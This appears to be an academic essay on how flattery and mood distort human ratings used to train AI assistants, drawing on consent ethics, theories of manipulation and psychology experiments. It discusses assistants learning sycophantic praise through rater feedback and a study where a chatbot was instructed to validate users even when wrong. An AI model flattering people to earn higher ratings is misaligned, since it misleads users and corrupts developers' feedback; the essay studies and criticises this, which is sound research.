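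Voluntariness is a harder condition to meet with paid raters, because the company asking whether they want to change a score also pays them. They may suspect that a changed score counts as an error, or that admitting they were flattered looks unprofessional. Similarly, a patient whose own doctor invites them to join a study may fear that refusing will mean worse care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the norm is to treat consent as invalid if the fear is well founded. Many people think that even an unfounded fear can make consent involuntary, because the relationship is so unequal. A company could reduce the problem by promising that changes won't affect pay or quality scores.

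Patients and research participants often fail to understand what they consent to, even when disclosure is good. People in clinical trials tend to overestimate the benefits, and many don't grasp that they might receive a placebo. Philosophers disagree about whether this invalidates their consent. Dougherty reports that Gopal Sreenivasan thinks researchers need only take reasonable steps to explain a trial, and that participants need only know what consenting means and have a basic idea of what they will undergo, such as injections.

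Sreenivasan's position makes sense if consent is mainly about treating people fairly, but it doesn't carry over to ratings. Suppose a developer explains the compliment's effect clearly, and the writer still thinks the compliment lowered the score. The developer has been fair to the writer, but the writer's answer is no evidence of how much compliments should count. A psychologist who studies flattery, on the other hand, might not need the explanation. The endorsement test requires the writer to understand the effect, and disclosure is only the usual way to bring that about.

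### How much a rater needs to know

Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose. The professional standard covers what doctors customarily mention, the reasonable person standard covers what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and the individual standard covers what this particular patient would find relevant, given their values. Raters seldom learn what influenced them, so a standard based on custom would require almost nothing. The individual standard fits the endorsement test best because the test is about each rater's own view. But a developer can't know beforehand what each rater cares about, so a practical compromise would be to tell everyone what a reasonable rater would want to know and let them ask for more.

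The writer has already read the praise in the review, so the developer would also need to explain why it was there, which a reasonable writer would want to know. An assistant's praise for dialogue is some evidence about the story if it praises dialogue only when the dialogue is good, but very little evidence if it praises nearly everyone because raters rewarded earlier compliments. Learning this might also annoy the writer, so the developer should ask separately whether they object to the practice.

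The size of the effect also matters, because a writer might not mind if compliments raised their rating of a review by a tenth of a point but object if they raised it by two points. A developer can only estimate the size by comparing groups of raters. Similarly, a doctor can say that one patient in fifty gets a certain side effect without knowing whether this patient will. To disclose the effect honestly, the developer would tell the writer that people who received reviews with compliments scored them about two points higher, on average, than people who received the same reviews without them.

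Dougherty offers a principle that helps decide what a developer can leave out. If someone has a duty to help you decide, and their failure explains your choice, they can't use that choice to justify interfering with you. If the missing information would have made no difference, they may have been negligent, but your choice doesn't result from their failure. By this reasoning, an omission invalidates a rater's endorsement only if the rater would have answered differently with the full information. The reason for the compliment and its approximate size could easily change the answer, whereas the formula behind the reward model probably wouldn't. Leaving out details like the formula also helps raters, because very long consent forms make it harder for people to understand what they are agreeing to.

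### Consent beforehand and hypothetical consent

A developer also has to decide when to ask. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, discusses a real case in which a woman's attitude changed twice. Before a canyon swing, Jessica told her boyfriend to push her off the cliff if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she told him repeatedly not to push her. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he wronged her, because her refusal cancelled the earlier permission and her later gladness didn't restore it.

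When raters sign up, a company could get their consent by telling them that some answers will contain praise and that praise tends to raise scores. The warning would have to be general, because a notice on each flattering answer would change how raters read it, and the company would no longer be measuring the effect of an ordinary compliment. Bioethicists usually disapprove of general consent, although since 2018 US federal rules have allowed people who donate blood in a medical trial to authorise its use in any future trial.

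The main weakness of prior consent is that the writer agrees before learning how compliments affect them. Sun describes someone who tries on a dress and must decide whether to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year. Even if they know everything about the dress, they don't know what their body or taste will be like by then. Sun limits the argument to serious interference with people's bodies, and a compliment hardly counts as that. But the endorsement test is meant to find out what raters think when they are well informed, and the writer is better informed after the compliment has added two points than before.

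Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to if they were able to decide. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows, on the grounds that most people would agree and nothing suggests that this patient wouldn't. The endorsement test is usually hypothetical too, but doctors presume consent because they can't ask the patient, whereas a developer can ask at least a sample of raters. Presuming that everyone would agree because most would is also wrong about some people. If 70% of writers would let a compliment count, a developer who presumes that they all would is wrong about the other 30%.

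### The dispute over consent given afterwards

Philosophers turned to subsequent consent as a way to justify paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions on a child as a kind of wager that the child will later see the wisdom of them. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, went further and based a general theory of justified paternalism on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, sets out the forms of consent that the theory recognises. People may consent explicitly before or after the interference. It is also enough if they are disposed afterwards to consent when asked or when given relevant information. The condition about information is very close to the endorsement test, except that it applies to an interference rather than a compliment.

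Van De Veer objected that people keep a right until they give it up, so consent on Tuesday can't explain why it was permissible to override the right on Monday. Chwang replies that consent gets its moral force from an attitude of not minding, by which a person gives up any claim to compensation, and that people can take this attitude before or after the event. Not minding differs from gratitude. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside, you may be glad that it happened and still demand payment for your soaked belongings. Similarly, a writer might be glad that a compliment kept them writing and still object to the company's use of it.

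Critics also objected that subsequent consent makes right and wrong depend on luck, since lightning might kill the person before they could consent. Chwang answers that luck can upset prior consent too, as when somebody tricks a surgeon into believing a patient agreed. If the surgeon's reasonable belief is a good enough defence, so is a reasonable expectation of later consent. For ratings, this would let a developer count on the endorsement of raters who left before anyone could ask them, but only with good evidence of what similar raters say when asked.

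Sun rejects Chwang's account with the case of a surgeon who is very good at predicting which results patients will like. A patient with a broken nose agrees to a repair and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves it. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged the patient, and would have done so even if the patient had been angry for years and only later stopped minding. This seems right. A company that secretly flatters raters who asked for plain feedback can't excuse itself by pointing out that they later stood by their scores. A rater can also acknowledge a compliment's effect, or not mind the compliment, without endorsing the score.

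The timing is less of a problem for ratings than for surgery, because a rating has most of its effects later. If a developer asks the writer about the 6 after the compliment but before training, the writer can still decide whether the company may use the score, even if consent can't change the moral status of the compliment that influenced it.

The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* makes a similar argument about stopping someone from crossing an unsafe bridge. Even if that person later condemns the interference, it was justified as long as nobody knew at the time that they would object. Once they have objected, any further interference would be wrong. Likewise, a writer's objection could give the company a reason to stop using the two extra points, whatever one thinks of the original compliment.

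### Debriefing and the withdrawal of data

Some psychologists already ask participants about their data after the influence but before the results are final. They can't always explain a study in advance, because telling people that an experiment is about flattery, for example, could ruin it. Instead, they debrief participants afterwards by explaining the study's true purpose and trying to correct any misunderstanding.

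Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduce the American Psychological Association's rules on deception in research. Under Standard 8.07, psychologists may use deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and there is no feasible and effective way to do the study without it. They may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and must "permit participants to withdraw their data". The association is revising its ethics code, and its task force had received more than 2,650 comments on a draft by August 2025 (Society of Addiction Psychology, 2025).

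These rules are for psychologists and may not apply to a company that collects feedback on a product. But the company could follow the same steps by collecting the writer's score, explaining how compliments affect scores, and letting the writer withdraw the 6. The deadline for withdrawing it should be the start of training, since deleting a rating from a file is much easier than removing its influence from a finished model.

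The right to withdraw data protects participants but is not a very good measure of endorsement. People may leave their data in because they don't care, or because withdrawing it takes effort. Those who do withdraw it remove the whole rating, including their opinion of the advice, even if they wanted to remove only the effect of the compliment.

Withdrawal can also distort the set of scores that remains. Suppose compliments added two points to the scores that 100 writers gave, and 40 of the writers, on learning this, decide that compliments should count for nothing. If those 40 withdraw their scores, compliments still add two points to each of the 60 that remain. If they lower their scores by two points instead, the average effect across all 100 falls to 1.2 points. Letting people withdraw respects those who object, but the reward model then learns only from those who don't. A company that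 copied the research rule should therefore let raters revise their scores as well as withdraw them.

### Permission does not make a rating accurate

Even perfect consent wouldn't show that a score was right. Philosophers sometimes say that consent has a moral "magic" because it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, but it can't make a mistaken judgment correct. Suppose the writer reads a full explanation of what compliments do, freely agrees to receive them, and then gives a 6 to a review that misread the story's ending. The company hasn't wronged the writer, but if the writer would have given a 4 without the compliment, the score is still too high, because agreeing to the compliment didn't remove its effect.

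An influence can also be proper without consent. Stevens and Casey (2023), in *Asking before arguing?*, point out that once people understand a reason, it changes their beliefs in ways that are partly outside their control. They ask whether this means we need people's consent before arguing with them, and conclude that we generally don't, although some cases may require it. If the review convinces the writer that the first page is dull, and the score goes up because the advice to cut it now looks sound, the argument has influenced the rating without permission, but nobody would want to remove that effect.

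A defender of the endorsement test can reply that it has raters judge how good the review is as encouragement, rather than give permission. On the constitutive view, that judgment is for suitable readers to make.

This is a good reply for qualities of that kind, but it gives up much of the analogy with consent. The conditions for valid consent still help to make a verdict reliable, because people who are confused, exhausted or worried about their pay are poor judges of their own standards. But the verdict lacks the authority of consent. A competent patient can refuse a blood transfusion for reasons every doctor considers mistaken, and the doctors must still respect the refusal. A developer has no similar duty to train a model on a mistaken rating.

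### Whether raters can consent for users

A patient consents to their own surgery, but the writer's rating of 6 also affects how the assistant treats people who have never rated anything. The writer can accept flattery only for themselves, not for those people.

One answer is to treat raters as proxies, like relatives who decide for an unconscious patient, but proxies act for people who can't decide for themselves, and most users can. Another answer is that users consent by choosing to use the assistant. For that consent to be informed, they would have to know that it flatters them, and many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described a sycophantic system as objective or fair.

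The best reply is that raters don't consent for users, and that a company needs a different justification for what it does to users. Measures that affect whole populations seldom depend on each person's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of traffic regulations, which can change accident rates on a large scale, though no one thinks every citizen must agree to them.

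It also discusses studies of anonymised health records, where the main risk is a breach of data security. Few patients could assess that risk reliably, so asking each of them for consent may offer little protection. Laws, technical safeguards and democratic decisions are more useful. Raters are in a similar position. The writer knows whether the encouragement was welcome, but can't tell what a reward model will learn from the 6 or whom the assistant will flatter as a result. The company has to take responsibility for that, using evidence about how the assistant affects its users.

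On this view, a rater's no settles more than a yes. If the writer says the compliment should count for nothing, the company can't treat the two extra points as the writer's preference, and it loses its main reason for training a model on them. If the writer says the compliment should count, the company has learned what one person wants from feedback on their own story. It still has to find out whether other users want the same, unless it uses the ratings only to adjust that writer's own assistant.

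## Theories of manipulation applied to flattery and mood

If flattery is manipulative, as people often say, a developer might not need to ask raters what they would stand by, because a theory of manipulation would already separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Under most of these theories, whether an influence is acceptable depends on what the influencer does or intends, while under the endorsement test it depends on the rater's informed verdict. The two approaches give the same result for some compliments but sharply different results for moods.

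### Five accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgment. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

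One view is that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal advertisement would if it could make people buy a drink without thinking about it. Taken literally, this view excludes everything Irving does, because Tonya still deliberates. It also excludes most flattery, because the writer reads the compliment and thinks about the advice. But counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, since it would include dressing up for a job interview, where one good outfit gives the interviewer very little information. Jason Hanna's narrower version covers only the intentional use of non-rational means that make someone's deliberation worse. It is then hard to say what counts as worse. A compliment might give the writer the confidence to finish the story and also make them a poorer judge of the advice, and philosophers haven't agreed on which kinds of reasons matter.

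*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as leading people astray, which philosophers now often call the trickery account. On this account, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to make another person fall short of these ideals. In one example, Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant. He doesn't deceive her, but he tries to make his preference weigh more with her than it should. A compliment can work similarly, by making a writer dwell on the praise when they should be judging the advice.

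Noggle chooses the influencer's ideals as the ones that count, which makes manipulation parallel to lying. Someone who sincerely says that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying, and an advertiser who sincerely believes in an emotional advertisement isn't manipulating anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant of this type.

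Noggle also considers using the target's own ideals as the standard, which would come close to the endorsement test, but rejects this partly because people could then manipulate others without knowing it. That is a good reason if the aim is to decide whom to blame. But a developer has to decide whether to trust a rating, and an influence that nobody knew about can spoil a rating just as much.

The standard objection to the trickery account is that nagging and peer pressure don't seem to trick anyone. Another objection, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, is that the account fails to unify the norms that manipulators supposedly get people to violate. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, accepts most of Noggle's view but thinks it counts too much as manipulation. Barnhill limits manipulation to causing lapses that typically go against the target's interests, or are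 likely to in the circumstances, and describes it more simply as making someone succumb to a weakness. Manipulative flattery exploits vanity, gullibility and perhaps insecurity. In one of Barnhill's fictional cases, Vice President Cheney wins President Bush's support for invading Iraq by praising him as a man who makes tough decisions.

The pressure account fits nagging better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor's pressure is stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion. However, the account doesn't cover someone like Iago, who manipulates Othello mainly by tricking him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation.

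On a fourth account, manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if its target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Susser and colleagues think covertness matters because people can take a known influence into account but "feel played" when they discover a hidden one. In a variant of this view, Radim Belohrad argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulators essentially deceive people about their intentions. This variant suits flattery well, since the writer can see the compliment but not the motive.

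Barnhill objects that some manipulation is obvious. A daughter may cancel a holiday because of her father's guilt trip even though she sees exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such manipulators have tried to hide their strategy and failed, but a father who says openly that his daughter should feel guilty hasn't tried to hide anything.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk therefore drops the requirement of secrecy. On this account, someone manipulates you if they aim to make you do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons you have for it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced the word "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care.

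The obvious objection to Klenk's account is that it covers far too much, including a lot of ordinary selling. Klenk reasonably replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, but this makes the account less useful for sorting ratings, because a developer who learns that a compliment was manipulative still doesn't know whether to discount the rating. Shlomo Cohen goes further, arguing that manipulation isn't even typically bad, since people use it all the time to calm each other's insecurities and make conversation easier. Flattery often has this use. Eylon and Heyd, in *Flattery*, trace the word to smoothing or flattening, and note that modern theorists seldom rank flattery among the worst vices.

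### The accounts applied to five cases

These accounts are mostly about people, so the examples begin with a human editor, rather than an AI model, giving the writer feedback on the short story. In each case below, the writer rates the feedback 6 out of 7 but would have given it a 4 without the influence.

- Deserved, sincere praise: the editor admires the dialogue, which really is excellent, and says so.
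- Insincere praise that happens to be true: the dialogue is excellent, but the editor found it dull and praises it only to get a better rating.
- Open flattery: the editor gushes about the story to get a better rating, and the writer sees this at once but enjoys it anyway.
- A gentle tone: the editor thinks the story isn't ready to publish, and says so kindly so that the writer will keep reading the advice.
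- A sunny day: the feedback is plain, and the writer reads it outdoors in good weather.

The table shows whether each account would count the case as manipulation, using Hanna's version of the view about reason. The last column gives the likely result of applying the endorsement test to the two-point difference. A writer *disowns* an influence if, once informed, they think the difference it made shouldn't count.

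| Case | Worsens reasoning | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Careless influence | Endorsement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved, sincere praise | No | No | No | No | No | Usually legitimate |
| Insincere but true praise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Usually corrupting, if the writer learns the motive |
| Open flattery | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes | Corrupting if the writer disowns it |
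| Gentle tone | No | No | No | No | Only if meant just to soothe | Usually legitimate |
| Sunny day | No | No | No | No | No | Usually corrupting |

Every account except the pressure account separates the sincere compliment from the insincere one, although the editor might use the same words in both. Noggle compares manipulation with lying, and a person who asserts something they don't believe is lying even if it turns out to be true. On Klenk's account, the insincere editor is manipulative because they would have praised bad dialogue just as readily. But a reward model learns only from the feedback and the score, which don't show what the editor thought, so a developer who wanted to discard the manipulative compliments couldn't identify them. Discarding them would also do little good, since the sincere compliment added the same two points.

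The endorsement test's result for insincere praise depends on what the writer learns. If they learn only that the compliment raised the score by two points, they have no reason to treat it differently from sincere praise. If they also learn that the editor didn't mean it, they will probably disown its effect, because they had taken it for an experienced reader's opinion. They would then withdraw credit for true praise, since the test can't check whether the dialogue is excellent.

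Sincere praise can also fail the test, even though none of the accounts treats it as manipulation. Suppose the writer's pleasure at an honest compliment made the editor's advice about the first page seem more useful than it was, and this raised the rating. If the writer thinks the pleasure shouldn't have had that effect, the extra points are corrupt, although the editor did nothing wrong. Removing insincere compliments from an assistant's answers therefore wouldn't be enough to make the ratings reliable.

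The accounts disagree about open flattery because they disagree about whether knowing of an influence protects people from it. If the writer sees through the flattery, the editor has at most tried to manipulate them on the hidden-influence account. On the trickery and careless-influence accounts, the editor's behaviour is just as manipulative as if the writer hadn't noticed. The flattery may also put some pressure on the writer, if they feel that a 4 would be ungrateful after so much praise. The writer already has most of the information relevant to the endorsement test, so the result depends mainly on whether they think the flattery should count.

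A gentle tone also works through feeling, but usually to help the writer take in the bad news. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling", and gives the example of describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. Susser and colleagues similarly distinguish nudges that exploit people's weaknesses from those that correct them. On Klenk's stricter view, an editor who softens the news only to avoid a scene is manipulating the writer, however kindly, but an editor who softens it to help the writer follow the reasons for revising is not.

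The editor couldn't defend every gentle tone by saying that bad news has to be delivered in some tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job candidate to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, the editor shouldn't choose a tone that makes "not ready" sound like "nearly ready".

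People may also disagree about how disappointed the writer ought to feel. According to Barnhill, people who argue over whether a sad film is manipulative are disagreeing about how much sadness is appropriate. The endorsement test gives a way to settle the question for feedback on the writer's own story, because the writer can decide how much a kind delivery matters to them.

### Moods without a manipulator

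The sunny day isn't manipulation on any of the accounts, because nobody used the weather to influence the writer. Barnhill gives the example of a homeowner who bakes cookies before showing a house to buyers, knowing that the smell will make them keener. This is manipulation, because a pleasant smell on one afternoon is a poor reason to buy a house. A bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window isn't manipulating anyone, because the smell of cookies is a good reason to buy cookies. If the smell in the house came from a neighbour's kitchen, nobody would have manipulated the buyers, but they might still offer too much.

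Barnhill doesn't count as manipulation even a case where somebody creates a mood deliberately. In the example, a father secretly gives his daughter ecstasy, and she becomes agreeable enough to cancel a trip. Barnhill's reason is that manipulation has to influence beliefs, desires or emotions more directly than a drug does. A rating that someone gave in that state would be useless to a developer, whether or not drugging them counts as manipulation.

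The endorsement test covers all of these cases because it concerns the difference in the rating, whatever caused it. Most writers would probably say that sunshine shouldn't add two points to feedback on a story. How much harm those points do depends on how the developer uses the ratings. If the writer compares two reviews on the same afternoon, and the sun improves both ratings equally, the choice between them doesn't change. But if people rate one version of an assistant in a sunny week and another in a rainy week, the effect of the weather will look like a difference in quality. A good mood could also affect direct comparisons if it made cheerful reviews seem better but not sober ones.

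People can also exploit moods they didn't cause. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. A company that asked users for ratings only after they had received good news would be doing something similar. On the hidden-influence account, the company's timing would be manipulation and the sunny day would not, even if both raised scores equally. This distinction is right for deciding whether to blame the company, but the developer should distrust both sets of ratings.

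### Flattery that nobody intended

An AI assistant could have written the feedback even if its developer never told it to flatter anyone. In the job application letter example, raters slightly preferred answers that contained praise, and training made praise more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm, which tries different designs and notifications and keeps those that get more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. Such an algorithm could easily end up using methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

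Noggle's account requires an intention to lead someone astray, so an assistant without intentions can't act manipulatively. Hanna also requires intentional influence, as do Susser and colleagues, and Michael Kligman and Charles Culver describe manipulative pressure as deliberate and calculated. On any of these views, the flattery would count as manipulation only if the assistant had the relevant intentions or the developer was using it as a tool.

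Klenk's account also requires an aim, but a much less specific one. Training arguably provides something like an aim, since it adjusts the assistant to get high scores. It then matters whether the assistant would have given the compliment even if the compliment revealed no reason to think well of the story. The assistant probably would have if raters rewarded praise for dull dialogue as much as praise for excellent dialogue. If raters reliably marked down undeserved praise, the assistant's compliments would depend on the quality of the dialogue, and it might not have given this one. A developer could test this by giving the assistant two versions of a story, one with good dialogue and one with bad, and counting the compliments each receives.

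Before ChatGPT was released, Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most of them couldn't represent cause and effect. Current assistants can explain clearly why a writer should cut a first page. But an assistant that can give good reasons may still give compliments that aren't based on any.

Responsibility could also lie with the developer. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting someone to do something and to be reckless about how. This might not describe a developer who did not know that ratings would teach an assistant to flatter. Researchers have since documented the problem repeatedly, so a developer who now trains on ratings without checking for it has much less of an excuse. Other philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence only resembles manipulation.

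The lack of an obvious flatterer may even make the flattery more effective. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that chatbots' answers look neutral because they seem to have no author or motive. They offer no experimental evidence for this, but it fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that many people described a sycophantic system as objective. A writer who would question a salesperson's compliment may not think to question an assistant's, so the influence can stay hidden without anyone intending to hide it.

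The endorsement test applies to the assistant's compliments whether or not the assistant has intentions. It can't show who is to blame for them, but a developer doesn't need to know that to decide how to treat the ratings.

### Hidden influence and disowned influence

A critic might say that the endorsement test only detects hidden influence. It works by telling raters something they didn't know, and people dislike discovering that others have secretly influenced them. Perhaps writers would lower the 6 because they felt manipulated, not because they thought compliments shouldn't count.

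In 1980, Robert Goodin proposed a test for manipulation that keeps these two matters apart. He asks first whether an interference is deceptive, and then whether it is "contrary to the putative will of those subject to it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The endorsement test resembles only the second question. If the critic were right, the two questions would always have the same answer, but in some cases they don't.

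People can know about an influence and disown it, yet still be affected by it. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She has no plans for children, knows exactly why she sees the advertisements and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Similarly, a writer may think that an editor's flattery should count for nothing and still give a 6, because they can't tell how much of their good opinion comes from it. This is persistence, which means that an influence continues to act after the person knows about it. Susser and colleagues accept that merely telling people they are targets of manipulation doesn't neutralise it, and say that people would also need to understand who is behind it, how it works and why. Zaire understands all of this and still has doubts. A developer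 who labelled every compliment in an assistant's answers would make the influence open, but wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Other influences are hidden but welcome. Suppose the editor puts praise at the start of the feedback so that the writer will be calm enough to take in the criticism. The writer doesn't notice, but is glad to learn of it later and thinks the feedback deserves two extra points for it, so the influence passes the endorsement test. Susser and colleagues would still see a harm if this was manipulation, because they think manipulation leaves people unable to understand their own behaviour even when it helps them reach their goals. They compare it to a lifelong bad habit that suddenly disappears, which would be welcome but also disturbing. Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. The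 writer can keep the rating of 6 on either view.

Whether an influence stays hidden can also depend on luck. Klenk points out that, on the hidden-influence account, a salesperson's trick stops being manipulation if the buyer happens to notice it. The endorsement test depends less on luck, because it concerns what the rater would think if informed. Two writers with the same standards should judge a compliment the same way, even if one of them overheard the editor planning it.

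The critic is right that hidden and disowned influences often go together. A writer who notices a compliment and thinks it shouldn't count can sometimes discount it before giving a score, so many of the disowned influences that remain in the ratings will be ones that nobody noticed. Anger at being deceived could also lower some scores. A developer could measure this by telling two groups of writers how much the compliment had raised their scores, and telling only the second group that the company had kept quiet about it. A larger drop in the second group would suggest that the secrecy itself had lowered the scores. Moods provide another check, because a sunny day can raise scores without anyone deceiving the writer. If writers also take back those points, they can't be doing so out of resentment.

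## What people do when told what influenced their judgment

Psychologists have often told people what influenced a judgment and then measured whether the influence persisted, but they have seldom asked whether people wanted it to. Their experiments are therefore good evidence about how well disclosure works, but only indirect evidence about endorsement. The results also differ between mood and flattery.

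### Pointing to the weather

The best-known evidence that disclosure can remove a mood's effect comes from two experiments that Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. They thought that people rating their lives treat their current mood as evidence unless something makes them doubt its relevance.

In one experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 students, either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of rain. *Subjective wellbeing* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2016) reports that students who heard nothing about the weather rated their lives at 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. With other students, the interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and first asked how the weather was, or explained that the study was about weather and mood. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall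 in *Mood as Information* that the difference between sunny and rainy days disappeared among these students.

Mentioning the weather changed the ratings only on rainy days. Schwarz and Clore had expected something like this, because they thought people look for explanations of bad moods more than of good ones. If they are right, telling raters what influenced them should correct gloomy raters better than cheerful ones. It should therefore work less well for flattery, because compliments put raters in a good mood.

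In the other experiment, 61 students each described a happy or sad event from their lives while sitting in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some of them that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed. Sad memories lowered students' ratings of their lives much less when they could blame the room. But the room wasn't the cause of their sadness, and a sad event is arguably relevant to how satisfied someone should be with their life. A developer who gives raters a plausible but false explanation could similarly persuade them to discount a feeling that belonged in the rating.

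Later studies with far more people found hardly any effect of weather for people to correct for. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a study of almost a million US residents that found no systematic effect on life satisfaction. Feddersen and colleagues found a tiny one in Australia by comparing the same people's answers from year to year. A substantially sunnier day (by one standard deviation) raised life satisfaction by about 0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas the gap in 1983 was 1.71 points.

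Yap, Lucas and colleagues (2017) tested mood more directly, in nine experiments with five to ten times as many participants as the originals. The average effect was about d = 0.15, less than a tenth of the original size, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The earlier experiments on mood and life satisfaction had averaged 11 people per group, so they could have detected only very large effects.

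In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) rejects the idea that the first sunny days of spring are special, which would explain why ordinary sunshine has so little effect. One reason is that the American study looked for larger effects on unseasonable days and found none. Simonsohn also points out that the gap in the original 1983 experiment was larger than the gap between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse. Schwarz replied that the experiment was about how people explain their moods, and that the later weather studies didn't measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could still be right.

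But the evidence that disclosure works is now much weaker. If the weather made no real difference to the ratings, there was nothing for disclosure to remove. If mood does have an effect of d = 0.15 and disclosure removes it completely, an experiment would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups (good or bad mood, with or without disclosure) to have an 80% chance of detecting the removal. Schwarz and Clore had about 14 students in each of their six groups.

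It is also unclear whether the effects on ratings of AI answers would be as small as those on life satisfaction. They could be larger, because people know a lot about their own lives, while a rater comparing two unfamiliar answers has less to go on and may rely more on mood. But Feddersen and colleagues found almost no effect of weather on answers to narrower questions, such as how satisfied people were with their job or home. They suggest that simpler questions leave less room for mood. Rating a single answer may also be fairly simple, in which case mood might have little effect on it.

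Even if the theory is right about moods, it gives less reason to expect that disclosure will remove the effect of flattery. Schwarz and Clore note that people easily misread moods because the source is usually out of mind, and that they discount a mood on learning that its source was irrelevant. But a writer's pleasure at a compliment in a review does come from the review. Telling the writer this doesn't show that the pleasure was about something else, so the writer still has to decide whether it should count.

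### Flattery that people see through

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested flattery that people recognised as flattery. They gave participants a department store leaflet that praised their fashion sense. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly saw the praise as an attempt to sell them clothes.

According to a summary by HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Chan and Sengupta did the research, some participants then had five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others could take as long as they liked. The hurried group rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably. Chan and Sengupta concluded that people automatically liked the store, and that their more critical considered opinion didn't replace that liking.

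In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. The critical opinion probably faded faster than the liking. If so, a writer who lowers a 6 to a 4 just after hearing about a compliment's effect might still give the same assistant a 6 the following week. A paid rater with ten seconds for each answer might never form the considered opinion.

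Chan and Sengupta also found that the flattery had much less effect on people who first wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, and more effect on those who first wrote about something they wanted to change. This suggests that flattery works by satisfying a wish to think well of oneself. It also means a rater's state of mind can change how much a compliment affects them. Someone who has just received a rejection letter may be easier to flatter, so a developer can't always measure the effects of mood and flattery separately.

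These results need some caution because at least one of the experiments was small, with 55 students, according to HKUST. The experimenters also didn't tell participants how much the flattery had affected them. Participants saw the store's motive for themselves, but they may not have realised that the praise was influencing them.

### Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning people helps when an AI system flatters them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with the same chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of the 2024 model GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

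Only the banner above the chat differed between the groups. One group saw no banner, and another saw a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain statement had no detectable effect on any measure. The table shows effect sizes (d) for the two explicit warnings, each compared with no banner. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

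| What participants reported | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Quality of its answers | No significant change | −0.14* |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | No significant change | No significant change |
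| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
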